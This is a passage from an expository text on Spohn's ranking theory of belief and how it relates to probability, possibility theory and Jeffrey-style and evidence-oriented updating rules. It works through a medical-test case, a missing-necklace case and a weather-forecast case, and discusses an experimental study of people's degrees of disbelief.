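Goldszmidt and Pearl think that orders of magnitude are often precise enough. The probability that a new book on someone's desk is about astrology may be less than one in a million, but it jumps to about 0.999 when the reader sees a zodiac sign on the first page. When probabilities change that much, and most everyday decisions have little at stake, the second decimal place hardly matters. They suggest that ranks 1, 2 and 3 for a proposition mean that a person believes, strongly believes and very strongly believes its negation, respectively. Wilson (2013), in *An Order of Magnitude Calculus*, instead starts with an arithmetic of orders of magnitude and then defines probability within it. The resulting functions are equivalent to ranking functions slightly more general than Spohn's.

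### Possibility theory

A second theory, possibility theory, matches plain conditioning exactly and needs no small number. It goes back to a 1978 paper by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh and grades each possibility from 0 (impossible) to 1 (fully possible). At least one possibility must have grade 1, and a proposition's grade is the highest among its possibilities. *Updating with belief functions, ordinal conditional functions and possibility measures* (Dubois and Prade, 2013) converts a rank κ into the grade e^(−κ), where e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. The lowest rank then becomes the highest grade, and the minimum rule becomes a maximum rule.

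The conditioning rule for an observation A gives grade 0 to the possibilities outside A and divides the grades of the others by the grade of A. It is a product rule because the grade of "A and B" equals the grade of A times the grade of B given A. Dividing powers of e means subtracting their exponents, so this is plain conditioning in another notation. Before the tests, the disease has grade e⁻³, about 0.05, and a positive result has grade e⁻², about 0.135. After the first positive result, the disease has grade 0.05/0.135, about 0.37, which is e⁻¹. After the second, the disease has grade 1 and "healthy" has grade 0.37. These grades add up to more than 1, so they are not probabilities.

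Dubois and Prade point out one difference between the two theories. If Spohn's ranks are natural numbers, as they assume for simplicity, every possibility has a grade above 0, so nothing is fully impossible. They recover plain conditioning as the limit of Spohn's milder update as the firmness it gives to the evidence grows without bound. The two theories update differently only when the evidence is uncertain, for which Dubois and Prade construct a different analogue of Jeffrey's rule.

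### Twenty unlikely rivals

The match with probability is exact only for infinitesimals, and for ordinary numbers it can fail badly. Suppose another patient's symptoms point to one common illness, which has rank 0. Twenty rarer illnesses, each with rank 1, would also explain the symptoms. By the minimum rule, the proposition that the patient has one of the rarer illnesses also has rank 1, so the doctor believes with firmness 1 that the patient has the common one.

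With a base of 0.1, each of the twenty rarer illnesses is a tenth as probable as the common one, so together they are twice as probable. The doctor believes that the patient has the common illness, although the probability of this is only 1/3.

Spohn compares possibilities in ranking theory to runners. In his comparison for probability theory, which fits this case, possibilities fight over territory, and a team holds as much land as all its members together. Many improbable possibilities can therefore outweigh a single probable one, whereas in ranking theory a group of implausible possibilities remains implausible however many it contains, just as a team of slow runners remains slow.

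A smaller base helps only if there are not too many rivals. With a base of 0.01 and twenty rivals, the probability of the common illness rises to 1/1.2, about 0.83, but a hundred rivals would bring it back down to 1/2. However many rivals there are, some ordinary base is small enough, but no single ordinary base works for every number. An infinitesimal base works for any finite number of rivals, because any finite multiple of an infinitesimal is still infinitesimal. Many small probabilities therefore never add up to a strong argument, as the lottery shows. Goldszmidt and Pearl describe this as something one must accept to have a notion of belief that is closed under logic.

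The same thing can happen with the evidence. Suppose twenty different harmless conditions can each cause a false positive, and each does so in one healthy person in 100, with no overlap between them. The rate of false positives is then 0.2, and one positive result raises the probability of Anna's disease only from 0.001 to about 0.005. In ranks, a false positive is still surprising to degree 2, and the disease still moves from 3 to 1. Ranks accumulate over successive results because the rule for "and" is addition, but they do not accumulate over alternative explanations because the rule for "or" is the minimum. This is a serious loss for a doctor choosing a treatment, since the number of possible causes of a false positive can matter more than how unlikely each one is.

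### Converting real probabilities into ranks

A program that reasons with ranks can get them from statistics. The usual method picks a base ε and assigns rank k to a probability between ε^(k+1) and ε^k. In *An Experimental Comparison of Numerical and Qualitative Probabilistic Reasoning*, Henrion and colleagues (2013) illustrate the method with a base of 0.1, but note that the ranking calculus is strictly valid only as ε approaches 0.

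One can then update the probabilities and convert the result into ranks, or convert first and update the ranks. *On the Relation between Kappa Calculus and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Darwiche and Goldszmidt, 2013) compares these two methods for bases that are not infinitesimal. In Anna's case they agree. They disagree if the test is slightly better and gives a false positive for only one healthy person in 200. That rate, 0.005, still rounds to rank 2, so updating the ranks puts the disease at rank 1 after one positive result, and the doctor believes that Anna is healthy. Updating the probabilities instead gives the disease a probability of about 0.17, which rounds to rank 0, so the doctor has no opinion.

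Giang and Shenoy (2013), in *On Transformations between Probability and Spohnian Disbelief Functions*, report that both teams' experiments involved finding faults in cars, and that ranks and probabilities did not always order the possible faults the same way. They attribute this difference to the rounding method and illustrate it with an example with four possibilities and a base of 0.2.

| Possibility | Probability | Rank by rounding | Rank by Giang and Shenoy's method |
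|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5185 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.2308 | 0 | 1 |
| Third | 0.1538 | 1 | 1 |
| Fourth | 0.0969 | 1 | 2 |

The third and fourth possibilities together have a probability of 0.2507, more than the second. But after rounding, "third or fourth" has rank 1 and the second has rank 0, so the more probable proposition is the more disbelieved. A different base would not solve this. Ranks are guaranteed to agree with probabilities only for an infinitesimal ε, but every ordinary positive probability is larger than an infinitesimal and would round to rank 0.

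Giang and Shenoy therefore drop the base and require only that a more probable proposition never have a higher rank than a less probable one. Their method lists the possibilities from most to least probable and gives the first rank 0. The rank then goes up by one after each possibility that is more probable than all those below it combined. In the table, the first possibility has probability 0.5185 and the others total 0.4815, so the second gets rank 1. The second is not more probable than those below it, which total 0.2507, so the third also gets rank 1. Giang and Shenoy prove that no method meeting their requirement distinguishes more levels.

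This method handles the twenty rivals sensibly. The common illness, with probability 1/3, does not outweigh the others, so all twenty-one illnesses get rank 0 and the doctor has no opinion about which one it is. But the method does not preserve distances. Applied to the colleague's probabilities for Anna's two tests, it gives rank 1 to a healthy person with exactly one positive result and rank 3 to a healthy person with two. The doctor's ranks were 2 and 4, where the 4 was the sum of the ranks of two independent errors. The errors are not independent in the new ranks, because 1 + 1 is not 3. Conditioning on both positive results still gives "ill" rank 0 and "healthy" rank 1.

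For the opposite direction, from ranks to probabilities, Giang and Shenoy use the number of possibilities at each rank. If k₀ possibilities have rank 0, k₁ have rank 1 and so on, a possibility with rank r gets a probability proportional to

1/(k₀ + 1) × 1/(k₁ + 1) × … × 1/(kᵣ + 1).

This makes each possibility more probable than all those of higher rank together, though sometimes only slightly. For example, with one illness at rank 0 and twenty at rank 1, the common illness has probability 21/41, and the others have 1/41 each, or 20/41 together.

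Giang and Shenoy also prove that their two methods are compatible with conditioning. If we convert any ranks to probabilities, apply Bayes' rule, and convert the result back, the remaining possibilities end up in the same order as under plain conditioning, but without any empty ranks between them. Closing these gaps discards the distances that Spohn introduced numbers to represent. If "ill" has rank 0 and "healthy" has rank 1, the conversion gives them probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, and it would do the same if "healthy" had rank 30. The theorem therefore shows that, after a person learns something for certain, this procedure gives her the same beliefs as plain conditioning, but not necessarily the same firmness of belief.

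### Why Spohn does not reduce ranks to probabilities

Spohn resists the idea that ranks are merely exponents of probabilities, although they behave much like them. His main reason is that belief and high probability treat conjunction differently. A conjunction of truths is true, even if there are infinitely many of them. Spohn takes belief to aim at truth, so he thinks that someone who believes each of a set of propositions must also believe their conjunction. But a conjunction of highly probable propositions need not be highly probable, as the lottery showed. In the 1988 paper he concludes that this difference seems to rule out reducing belief to probability, and that the second-best course is to develop both theories as far as possible and then study how they are related.

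Infinitesimals weaken this argument but do not remove it. A person who believes whatever has a probability infinitesimally close to 1 can safely combine any finite number of beliefs, but infinitely many infinitesimals can add up to an ordinary number. Spohn concedes in a note that one might conclude he should have built the whole theory on infinitesimals. He replies only that he is happier with his version and did not want to burden it with nonstandard numbers. A reader who doesn't share this preference for simplicity can treat finite ranks as shorthand for infinitesimal probabilities.

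Probability also offers things that ranks do not. Spohn sees no counterpart in ranking theory to integration, which is used to calculate the expected values that the standard theory of rational decision requires. Giang and Shenoy add that a probability can be interpreted as the highest price a risk-neutral person would pay for a ticket worth one dollar if the proposition is true. They know of no similar interpretation for ranks, and their conversion of ranks into probabilities is partly meant to supply one. Wilson instead develops a decision theory directly for orders of magnitude, and it supports an amended version of an earlier proposal by Pearl. In his survey of ranking theory, Spohn (2009) treats ranks and probabilities as complementary.

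### A test of the dictionary on people

Goldszmidt and Pearl offered the exponent reading partly as a model of how people form plain beliefs from probabilities. Experiments can test whether people's own degrees of disbelief look like logarithms. In *What I Disbelieve* (2026), Go and Anderson, psychologists at the University of Waterloo, asked students to grade propositions from 0 ("not surprising") through higher whole numbers ("surprising") to infinity ("impossible").

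| Experiment | Students analysed | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 168, online | Ranks and probabilities for languages in Quebec, September temperatures in Boston and a co-worker's taste in music |
| 2 | 63, in the laboratory | The same |
| 3 | 200, online | Ranks for propositions and their negations, with house prices and a lottery in place of languages |
| 4 | 201, mostly online | Ranks and probabilities after games of hide-and-seek against a computer |
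| 5 | 209, online | Ranks for the colour of a ball drawn from an urn |
| 6 | 290, online | The same, followed by bets |

The students had little difficulty giving sensible ranks. In Experiment 1, the median rank was 0 for a Quebecer who speaks only French, 1 for one who speaks only English, 5 for only Spanish and 10 for only Urdu.

The logarithmic relation did poorly in the first three experiments. A logarithmic curve explained about 4% of the variation in ranks in Experiment 1, and in Experiments 2 and 3 it fitted worse than a flat line through the average. An exponential curve did better each time, though it explained only 5% to 40% of the variation. In Experiments 1 and 2, the students reported their probabilities by adjusting a grid of 100 squares. The program had first filled in the grid from their ranks with a logarithmic formula, which makes the poor logarithmic fit more surprising.

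In Experiment 4, the students had to learn probabilities by playing hide-and-seek with cartoon children. Each child hid in one of three rooms, choosing each room with a fixed probability, such as 80%, 15% and 5%. The students searched for each child 70 times and hid 70 times, then gave their ranks and probabilities for the rooms. The logarithmic curve explained 55.4% of the variation and the exponential curve 54.8%. Go and Anderson prefer the logarithmic curve, which also has one fewer parameter, and call this their best evidence for the predicted relation.

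The results are only weak evidence for or against the dictionary. Before fitting the curves, Go and Anderson compressed the ranks with a function that turns 10 into about 3 and 100 into about 5.3, to limit the effect of very large answers. The dictionary predicts a logarithmic relation for the original ranks, so a good fit to compressed ranks supports it only indirectly. The poor fits don't count heavily against it either, because the analysis estimated a single base for each experiment, although some students used a scale from 0 to 10 and others one from 0 to 100. The pooled answers would have looked noisy even if every student had followed the dictionary with their own base.

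The students' treatment of "or" is clearer. In Experiment 1, the median ranks were 5 for Spanish, 10 for Urdu and 8 for "Spanish or Urdu", where the minimum rule requires 5. They were 3 for jazz, 6 for opera and 5 for "jazz or opera". The median followed the rule only for temperatures. In Experiment 3, about 31% of the answers equalled the lower rank and 37% fell between the two. Go and Anderson conclude that people average the two ranks. This is evidence against the minimum rule as a description of how people judge, but the results also conflict with probability theory, in which "Spanish or Urdu" can never be less probable than "Spanish".

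Go and Anderson also report that ranks matched the true probabilities in the hide-and-seek game better than the students' own probability estimates did. They base this on the opponent who used all three rooms equally, for whom 56% to 58% of the students gave matching ranks and 31% to 34% gave matching probabilities. But students only had to rank the rooms equally to match, while their probability estimates had to be about a third for each room. Across all the opponents, probability estimates correlated more strongly with the truth (0.87) than two-sided ranks did (0.77).

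The urn in the last two experiments held 30 red balls and 60 that were black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but also on "black or yellow" rather than on "red or yellow". No assignment of probabilities makes both preferences reasonable, a puzzle known as the Ellsberg paradox. In Experiment 6, 49% of the students showed this pattern in their first pair of bets, but only 9% showed it in their ranks. However, students could express ties in their ranks but not in a single bet. When Go and Anderson counted all four rounds of betting, which let students split their choices evenly, the pattern fell to 1.4%.

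The same experiment casts doubt on another of their findings, that students disbelieved both a proposition and its negation only in the lottery task. Each ball is red, black or yellow, so the four propositions the students graded form two pairs of opposites, "red" with "black or yellow" and "black" with "red or yellow". If each student had given 0 to at least one proposition in each pair, at least half of all the answers would have been 0, but the median answer was 3.

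None of the six experiments tested conditioning. Go and Anderson never asked for ranks before and after the same piece of evidence, or for the rank of one proposition given another. Experiment 4 comes closest, because the students learned from what they saw, but they gave their ranks only at the end of each game. Go and Anderson also never asked for the rank of an "and" statement, although the rule for "and" defines conditional ranks. They name belief revision as a subject for further research. Anna's case would make a simple test. People would rate how surprising the disease is, and how surprising a positive result would be with and without it. They would then see the positive result and rate the disease again, to show whether its rank had changed by the difference between their two ratings of the result.

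## One doubtful witness and Jeffrey-style updating

Often a person is unsure of the evidence itself, whereas Anna's doctor was certain of each test result and unsure only of what it meant. Suppose a necklace is missing and exactly one of three people took it. A detective ranks Adam at 0, Beth at 2 and Carl at 5, so she believes with firmness 2 that Adam is the thief. A neighbour then tells her that he saw the thief leave and that it wasn't Adam. It was dark and he may be mistaken, but after hearing him she believes "not Adam" with firmness 3.

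Plain conditioning would rule Adam out permanently. Spohn thinks information is seldom firm enough for that. His rule takes two inputs, a proposition and the firmness with which the person believes it afterwards. It first lowers all the possibilities that fit the proposition by the same amount, so that the lowest is at 0. This takes Beth from 2 to 0 and Carl from 5 to 3. It does the same for the possibilities that don't fit, but Adam is already at 0 and stays there. It then raises those possibilities by the firmness, here 3, which moves Adam from 0 to 3.

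| Thief | Before | Each group shifted to 0 | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Beth | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Carl | 5 | 3 | 3 |

The detective now believes with firmness 3 that Beth took the necklace. Carl is still three ranks worse than Beth, because the neighbour said nothing to separate them, but he has drawn level with Adam. In general, if a person comes to believe A with firmness n, her new rank κ′ for a possibility w is

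κ′(w) = κ(w) − κ(A) if w is in A,

κ′(w) = κ(w) − κ(not-A) + n if it is not.

Both A and not-A must have finite ranks beforehand. The rule is result-oriented, since n measures how firmly the person believes A after the update. An evidence-oriented rule would instead take as input how much the neighbour's word changed the firmness of that belief.

### What the firmness controls

Any firmness above 0 would have made the detective suspect Beth. The exact value matters when later evidence counts against this suspicion, for instance when the detective learns that Beth was abroad that night.

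| Firmness of "not Adam" | Adam | Beth | Carl | Suspect now | Suspect if Beth is ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | Adam or Beth | Adam |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | Beth | Adam |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | Beth | Adam or Carl |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 3 | Beth | Carl |
| Infinity | – | 0 | 3 | Beth | Carl |

The last column depends on which is stronger, the detective's trust in the neighbour or her disbelief that Carl did it. Clara's news about Ben involved the same kind of comparison.

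Infinite firmness gives plain conditioning. Firmness 0 makes her suspend judgement about Adam, and the same setting is used for contraction, which means giving up a belief. Huber describes the update as two steps. In this case, the first step lowers the ranks of Beth and Carl by 2, which leaves Adam and Beth tied at 0, so she suspends judgement about Adam. The second step raises Adam's rank by 3.

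The rule also applies to propositions the person already believes. Before she met the neighbour, the detective believed "Adam" with firmness 2. Updating on "Adam" with firmness 4 would put Beth at 4 and Carl at 7, and updating with firmness 2 would change nothing. Firmness 1 would put Beth at 1 and Carl at 4, which would weaken her belief in Adam's guilt. Spohn notes that in this last case it would be wrong to say she had learned that Adam did it. She must have received some reason against it, though not enough to change her mind.

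### Jeffrey's rule for probabilities

Spohn says that he "completely borrowed" his rules from the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who published the corresponding rule for probabilities in 1965. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey illustrates it with an example from Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell. A listener is about to hear a recording of Shakespeare read by one of two English actors, Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud. He gives each a probability of about 0.5. After hearing the voice, he raises Gielgud's probability to about 0.9.

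This should also affect what he thinks about other things, such as whether the reader loved the actress Vivien Leigh. Jeffrey says only that this is probable if the reader is Olivier and improbable if he is Gielgud. If those probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, the listener's probability that the reader loved Leigh is 0.5 before the recording starts. The voice is not evidence about either actor's love life, so he keeps both conditional probabilities and weights them by his new probabilities for the actors, 0.1 for Olivier and 0.9 for Gielgud. This gives 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.01, or about 0.11.

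With P for the old probabilities and Q for the new, Jeffrey's rule is

Q(B) = P(B|A) × Q(A) + P(B|not-A) × Q(not-A).

Since A ends up at rank 0 and not-A at rank n, the corresponding rule for ranks is

κ′(B) = min{κ(B|A) + 0, κ(B|not-A) + n}.

The listener initially gives both actors rank 0. Suppose he disbelieves to degree 2 that the reader loved Leigh, given Gielgud, and disbelieves to degree 2 that the reader did not love her, given Olivier. At first he has no opinion on whether the reader loved Leigh. If the voice makes him believe with firmness 1 that the reader is Gielgud, Olivier's rank rises to 1, and "the reader loved Leigh" gets rank min{2 + 0, 0 + 1} = 1. He now disbelieves it only to degree 1, because he could still be wrong about the voice.

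By the minimum rule, κ′(B) is the lower of κ′(A and B) and κ′(not-A and B). By the definition of conditional ranks, these are κ′(A) + κ′(B|A) and κ′(not-A) + κ′(B|not-A). The ranking formula follows if we assume that the update leaves the conditional ranks unchanged, a property called rigidity. Jeffrey shows that his own rule is correct exactly when the conditional probabilities stay unchanged, but *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* points out that he did not think they always do.

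Probabilities with a base of 0.1 closely match the necklace example. The detective's old ranks become odds of 1 to 0.01 to 0.00001, and the neighbour lowers Adam's probability to 0.001.

| Thief | Old rank | Old probability | New rank | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0 | 0.990 | 3 | 0.001 |
| Beth | 2 | 0.0099 | 0 | 0.998 |
| Carl | 5 | 0.00001 | 3 | 0.001 |

### Conditioning on what the witness said

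If the detective is certain that the neighbour said it wasn't Adam, she could instead condition plainly on the fact that the neighbour said this. She would need to know how surprising the statement would be in each case. Suppose it would surprise her to degree 5 if Adam were the thief and not at all if Beth or Carl were. Together with the statement, Adam then has rank 0 + 5 = 5, Beth 2 + 0 = 2 and Carl 5 + 0 = 5. Plain conditioning subtracts the lowest rank, 2, and leaves 3, 0 and 3, as before.

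So a finite firmness can stand in for certain evidence about something the detective has left out of her list of possibilities. Spohn accepts this. He imagines six ways of learning that there are tigers in the Amazon jungle, from reading a sensational newspaper story to going there and seeing them. He answers the possible objection that these are six different pieces of evidence by saying that a person may not be considering possibilities fine enough to tell them apart, and that the six cases then differ only in how firmly she accepts the same proposition.

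Jeffrey's reason for avoiding the finer description is stronger. The listener recognises Gielgud by definite features of the sound, but he can't put them into a sentence. If someone else wrote out that immensely long sentence, the listener would not recognise it as what he had heard. "The senses are not telegraph lines", Jeffrey writes, and we usually recognise faces, handwriting and food in the same way. He also quotes Frank Ramsey, who pointed out in the 1920s that a person may think she perceives or remembers something without being sure.

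The neighbour's words are easy to write down, so choosing between the two methods for them is mostly a matter of convenience. His hesitation and tone of voice are harder to write down. To condition on those, the detective would have had to decide beforehand how surprising every possible manner of speaking would be if Adam were guilty and if he were innocent.

### More than two alternatives

Suppose the neighbour adds that the thief was rather short, which fits Beth best, Carl fairly well and Adam badly. The detective then ranks Adam at 3, Beth at 0 and Carl at 1. An update on "not Adam" could not produce these ranks, because it would keep Carl three ranks behind Beth.

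The general rule starts from a partition, a division of the possibilities into cells E₁, E₂, … of which exactly one contains the truth. Experience gives each cell Eᵢ a new rank nᵢ, and the lowest of these is 0. Jeffrey's rule and Huber's statement of Spohn's are then

Q(B) = P(B|E₁) × Q(E₁) + P(B|E₂) × Q(E₂) + …

κ′(B) = min{κ(B|E₁) + n₁, κ(B|E₂) + n₂, …}.

If the detective cares only about who did it, the formula just replaces her old ranks with the new ones. Jeffrey remarks that the matching case in probability would amount to starting from scratch. The rule is useful when the cells contain several possibilities, so that a change of mind about the cells affects other beliefs. Suppose the detective also wonders whether the thief has kept the necklace or sold it. She thinks Adam would keep it and Beth would sell it, but she has no idea what Carl would do.

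| Thief | Kept, before | Sold, before | New rank of the thief | Kept, after | Sold, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Beth | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Carl | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At first she believed with firmness 1 that the thief still had the necklace. Now "sold" has rank min{1 + 3, 0 + 0, 0 + 1} = 0 and "kept" has rank min{0 + 3, 2 + 0, 0 + 1} = 1, so she believes with firmness 1 that the thief has sold it, even though the neighbour said nothing about a sale. She still has some doubt, mainly because Carl is now a more serious suspect than before and might well have kept the necklace.

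Huber requires the partition to be the finest one whose ranks the experience directly affects. If the detective used only "Adam" and "not Adam", she would ignore what the neighbour said about height, and Carl would end up at 3. Spohn proves that the two-cell rule is a special case of the rule for partitions, which he calls the most general law of belief change he can conceive of in terms of ranks.

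### Sophia's sunny Tuesday

The rule also settles the case that defeated AGM theory, in which Sophia trusted a forecast of rain for Tuesday and Wednesday and then saw the sun on Tuesday. Huber gives ranks to all sixteen combinations and lets her accept first the forecast and then the sunshine with firmness 13. These five combinations matter most:

| Tuesday | Wednesday | Forecasts always right? | Rain forecast for both days? | Before | After the forecast | After Tuesday |
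|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Sun | Yes | No | 0 | 13 | 26 |
| Rain | Rain | Yes | Yes | 2 | 0 | 13 |
| Sun | Sun | Yes | No | 5 | 18 | 11 |
| Sun | Sun | No | Yes | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| Sun | Rain | No | Yes | 10 | 8 | 1 |

The forecast starts at rank 2, so the first update subtracts 2 from the combinations that include it and adds 13 to the others. A sunny Tuesday then has rank 7, so the second update subtracts 7 from the combinations with a sunny Tuesday and adds 13 to those with a rainy Tuesday. Sophia concludes that she heard the forecast correctly and that forecasts are not always right. She also goes back to believing that Wednesday will be sunny.

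Which explanation Sophia accepts depends on how firmly she accepted the forecast. If the firmness had been 1 instead of 13, the third combination would have had rank 6 after the forecast and the fourth rank 7. On seeing the sun, she would have concluded that she had misheard and kept trusting forecasts. At firmness 2, she could not have decided between the two explanations.

### Undoing an update

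Suppose the neighbour rings the detective to say that he was thinking of a different evening. She can cancel the effect of his testimony by updating on "Adam" with firmness 2, which is how firmly she believed it before he testified. Adam moves from 3 to 0. Beth and Carl are at 0 and 3. The lower of these is already 0, so she only needs to add 2 to each, which puts them at 2 and 5 and restores her original ranks. Spohn proves that this always works for a proposition and its negation when both have finite ranks, and that it works for a partition if the person gives every cell its old rank.

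The detective has to remember the 2, because here too the new ranks do not show how surprising the evidence was. The update erases the old distance between the two groups but keeps the distances within each group, so the detective still thinks that Adam, if guilty, would have kept the necklace.

If she had conditioned plainly on "not Adam", both possibilities in which Adam is the thief would have infinite rank, and the difference of 1 between them would also be lost. Remembering the 2 would not restore it. No later update could return Adam to the list, because the rule would have to subtract infinity from infinity.

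### A rule that starts after the experience

Nothing so far explains why the neighbour should leave the detective at firmness 3 instead of 1 or 30. Spohn says that no rule of this kind can explain this. In his view, such a rule specifies how a person should adjust the rest of her beliefs once her attitude to some proposition has changed, but one cannot reasonably judge whether the way experience caused that first change was rational or irrational. He calls this the revolutionary point of Jeffrey's rule. The form of both rules reflects this point, because their input, a set of new probabilities or ranks for the cells, is already a state of mind.

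The drawback is that the rule permits a great deal. A gullible detective who comes away from the neighbour with firmness 30 follows it as faithfully as a careful one. Jeffrey's own account seems less strict than Spohn's here, since he says that the listener can have good reason to be pretty sure it was Gielgud without being able to state it. So a person can get the first change right or wrong, even if the rule doesn't cover it. Spohn's list of tiger reports also runs from the least to the most convincing, which suggests that some degrees of firmness suit a source better than others.

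In Huber's account, a stranger's forecast, a trusted friend's word and a look out of the window can each make Sophia believe that it is raining, and the numbers reflect how reliable she takes each source to be. But under a result-oriented rule, the resulting firmness does not depend on reliability alone. The neighbour's statement would have surprised the detective to degree 5 if Adam were guilty. Because she had believed in his guilt with firmness 2, the statement left her believing in his innocence with firmness 3. If she had believed in his guilt with firmness 4, the same statement would have left her believing in his innocence with firmness 1.

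## Two conflicting witnesses and the order of evidence

The detective now finds a second witness and starts again from her original ranks, with Adam at 0, Beth at 2 and Carl at 5. The neighbour tells her the thief wasn't Adam, and a postman who passed the house that evening tells her it wasn't Beth. Both can be right only if Carl took the necklace, which she strongly disbelieves. Suppose she accepts "not Adam" with firmness 3 and "not Beth" with firmness 4. Under the result-oriented rule, which sets how firmly she believes a claim once she has heard it, her conclusion depends on which witness she hears first.

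| Witnesses heard so far | Adam | Beth | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Neighbour | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Neighbour, then postman | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Postman | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Postman, then neighbour | 3 | 0 | 1 |

If the postman comes last, she believes that Beth is innocent, and she can't decide between Adam and Carl. If the neighbour comes last, she believes with firmness 1 that Beth did it. Either way, she believes the last witness and no longer believes the first.

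### Why the order matters

The result-oriented rule fixes a claim's final firmness, so the size of the shift depends on how firmly the claim was held before. To reach firmness n for A, the detective has to raise the ranks of the possibilities outside A, relative to those inside, by n − τ(A), where τ(A) is A's current two-sided rank. Before she hears any witness, "not Beth" has two-sided rank 2, so the postman's testimony would raise Beth's rank by 2 relative to the other possibilities. If she hears the neighbour first, "not Beth" falls to −3, and the postman's testimony then produces a relative shift of 7.

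| Order | Adam raised by | Beth raised by | Sums (Adam, Beth, Carl) | After shifting the lowest to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour first | 5 | 7 | 5, 9, 5 | 0, 4, 0 |
| Postman first | 7 | 2 | 7, 4, 5 | 3, 0, 1 |

So the same firmness of 4 stands for much stronger evidence if the postman comes second.

The order makes no difference if neither update changes the two-sided rank of the other claim, because both orders then apply the same two shifts. Spohn proves this for an important case. His condition is that "A and B", "A and not-B" and "not-A and B" all have rank 0, which means that the person has no opinion about A or about B and would not be surprised if just one of them were true. Accepting A with firmness a and B with firmness b then gives these ranks in either order:

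| Possibility | Before | After both updates |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 0 |
| A and not-B | 0 | b |
| not-A and B | 0 | a |
| neither | r | r + a + b |

Clara met this condition when she believed only that at least one guest would come. Her final state depended on which guest she heard about first under both order-only repairs, but not under the result-oriented rule.

The detective's ranks don't meet the condition. If A is "not Adam" and B is "not Beth", the three propositions are "Carl did it" (rank 5), "Beth did it" (rank 2) and "Adam did it" (rank 0).

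Spohn's condition is sufficient but not necessary, and he mentions that there are more general conditions that require clumsy calculations. For instance, Clara's original ranks, which put "only Ben comes" at 2, fail the condition, but news about Anna and news about Ben still give the same result in either order. Hunter's *Parallel Belief Revision* (2013) gives independence as another sufficient condition. If A and B are independent, an update on one does not change the rank of the other.

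### A rule that adds up the evidence

In 1991, Prakash Shenoy proposed an evidence-oriented rule, which takes as input the strength of the evidence, regardless of what the person believed before. For a report of strength z in favour of A, the detective adds z to the rank of every possibility outside A, then subtracts the same amount from all the ranks so that the lowest is 0.

Suppose the neighbour's report now has value 3 and the postman's has value 4. If the neighbour's report comes first, it changes the ranks from 0, 2, 5 to 3, 2, 5, and shifting them down by 2 gives 1, 0, 3. The postman's report then changes these to 1, 4, 3, and shifting them down by 1 gives 0, 3, 2. If the postman's report comes first, it changes 0, 2, 5 to 0, 6, 5, which needs no shift. The neighbour's report then changes these to 3, 6, 5, and shifting them down by 3 gives 0, 3, 2 again.

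Adam gets 3 and Beth gets 4 in either order, because addition does not depend on order. The shifts lower every suspect's rank by the same amount, so the differences between the ranks stay the same. The detective ends up believing with firmness 2 that Adam did it. She would suspect Carl only if the neighbour's value were above 5 and the postman's above 3, since Carl started five ranks behind Adam and three behind Beth.

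Huber states the rule for a partition into cells E₁, E₂, … with values z₁, z₂, …, the lowest of which is 0:

κ′(B) = min{κ(B and E₁) + z₁, κ(B and E₂) + z₂, …} − m,

where m is the lowest of the sums κ(Eᵢ) + zᵢ. Like the result-oriented rule, it moves each cell as a block and so keeps all distances within a cell.

The evidence-oriented rule also makes evidence easier to withdraw. If the neighbour takes back his statement after both have spoken, the detective adds 3 to the ranks of Beth and Carl. This changes her ranks from 0, 3, 2 to 0, 6, 5, the same as if she had heard only the postman. She needs to remember how strong the neighbour's evidence was, but not what she believed when she heard it. The result-oriented rule can undo the latest update but may fail to undo an earlier one. Under that rule, her ranks after both statements are 0, 4, 0. Restoring her old firmness of 2 in "Adam" gives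 0, 6, 2, while the postman alone would have left her at 0, 4, 5.

The drawback is that a report may fail to convince. When the neighbour comes second, the detective already believes with firmness 5 that Adam did it, and the neighbour's statement only lowers this to 2. This violates the Success axiom of AGM theory, which requires a person to believe whatever she revises by. In *Belief Revision with Unreliable Observations*, Boutilier, Friedman and Halpern note that this axiom is rarely criticized and argue against it when observations may be wrong. Witnesses may be wrong, and it would be odd if a detective with strong evidence against Adam had to disregard it whenever someone spoke up for him.

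### The same dispute about Jeffrey's rule

Jeffrey's rule depends on order in the same way. Suppose the listener starts with a probability of 0.5 each for Olivier and Gielgud, then has two impressions of the voice. He sets Gielgud's probability to 0.9 after one and to 0.6 after the other. His final probability for Gielgud is whichever value he set last, and the earlier impression has no effect on it.

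As Huber notes, Shenoy's rule corresponds to a rule for probabilities that the philosopher Hartry Field published in 1978. Field's input is in effect the factor by which an experience multiplies the odds. An impression that would raise the probability of Gielgud from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the odds by 9, and one that would raise it from 0.5 to 0.6 multiplies them by 1.5. Starting from even odds, the two impressions together give odds of 13.5 to 1 for Gielgud, a probability of about 0.93, in either order. Since ranks behave like logarithms of probabilities, multiplication in Field's rule corresponds to addition in Shenoy's.

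Defenders of Jeffrey's rule can reply that the two orders involve different experiences. The listener must hear something that slightly favours Gielgud to go from 0.5 to 0.6, but something that favours Olivier by a factor of 6 to go from 0.9 to 0.6. The same reply applies to the detective, who must shift by 2 in one order and by 7 in the other to reach "not Beth" with firmness 4. This shows that the result-oriented rule is not inconsistent, but it also means that a firmness assigned to a witness in advance does not describe the witness alone.

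Field's version has its own problem, which the philosopher Daniel Garber pointed out in 1980. If an experience repeats exactly, the rule counts it again each time. A listener who plays the same second of the recording three times would reach odds of 729 to 1, although he learned nothing new after the first.

### When order should matter

The two witnesses conflict because the detective so strongly disbelieves that Carl did it, and Spohn would therefore allow their order to matter. But conflict alone seems a poor reason for her to favour the witness she met last. Both men describe the same evening, neither has spoken to the other, and the order in which she met them has nothing to do with who took the necklace.

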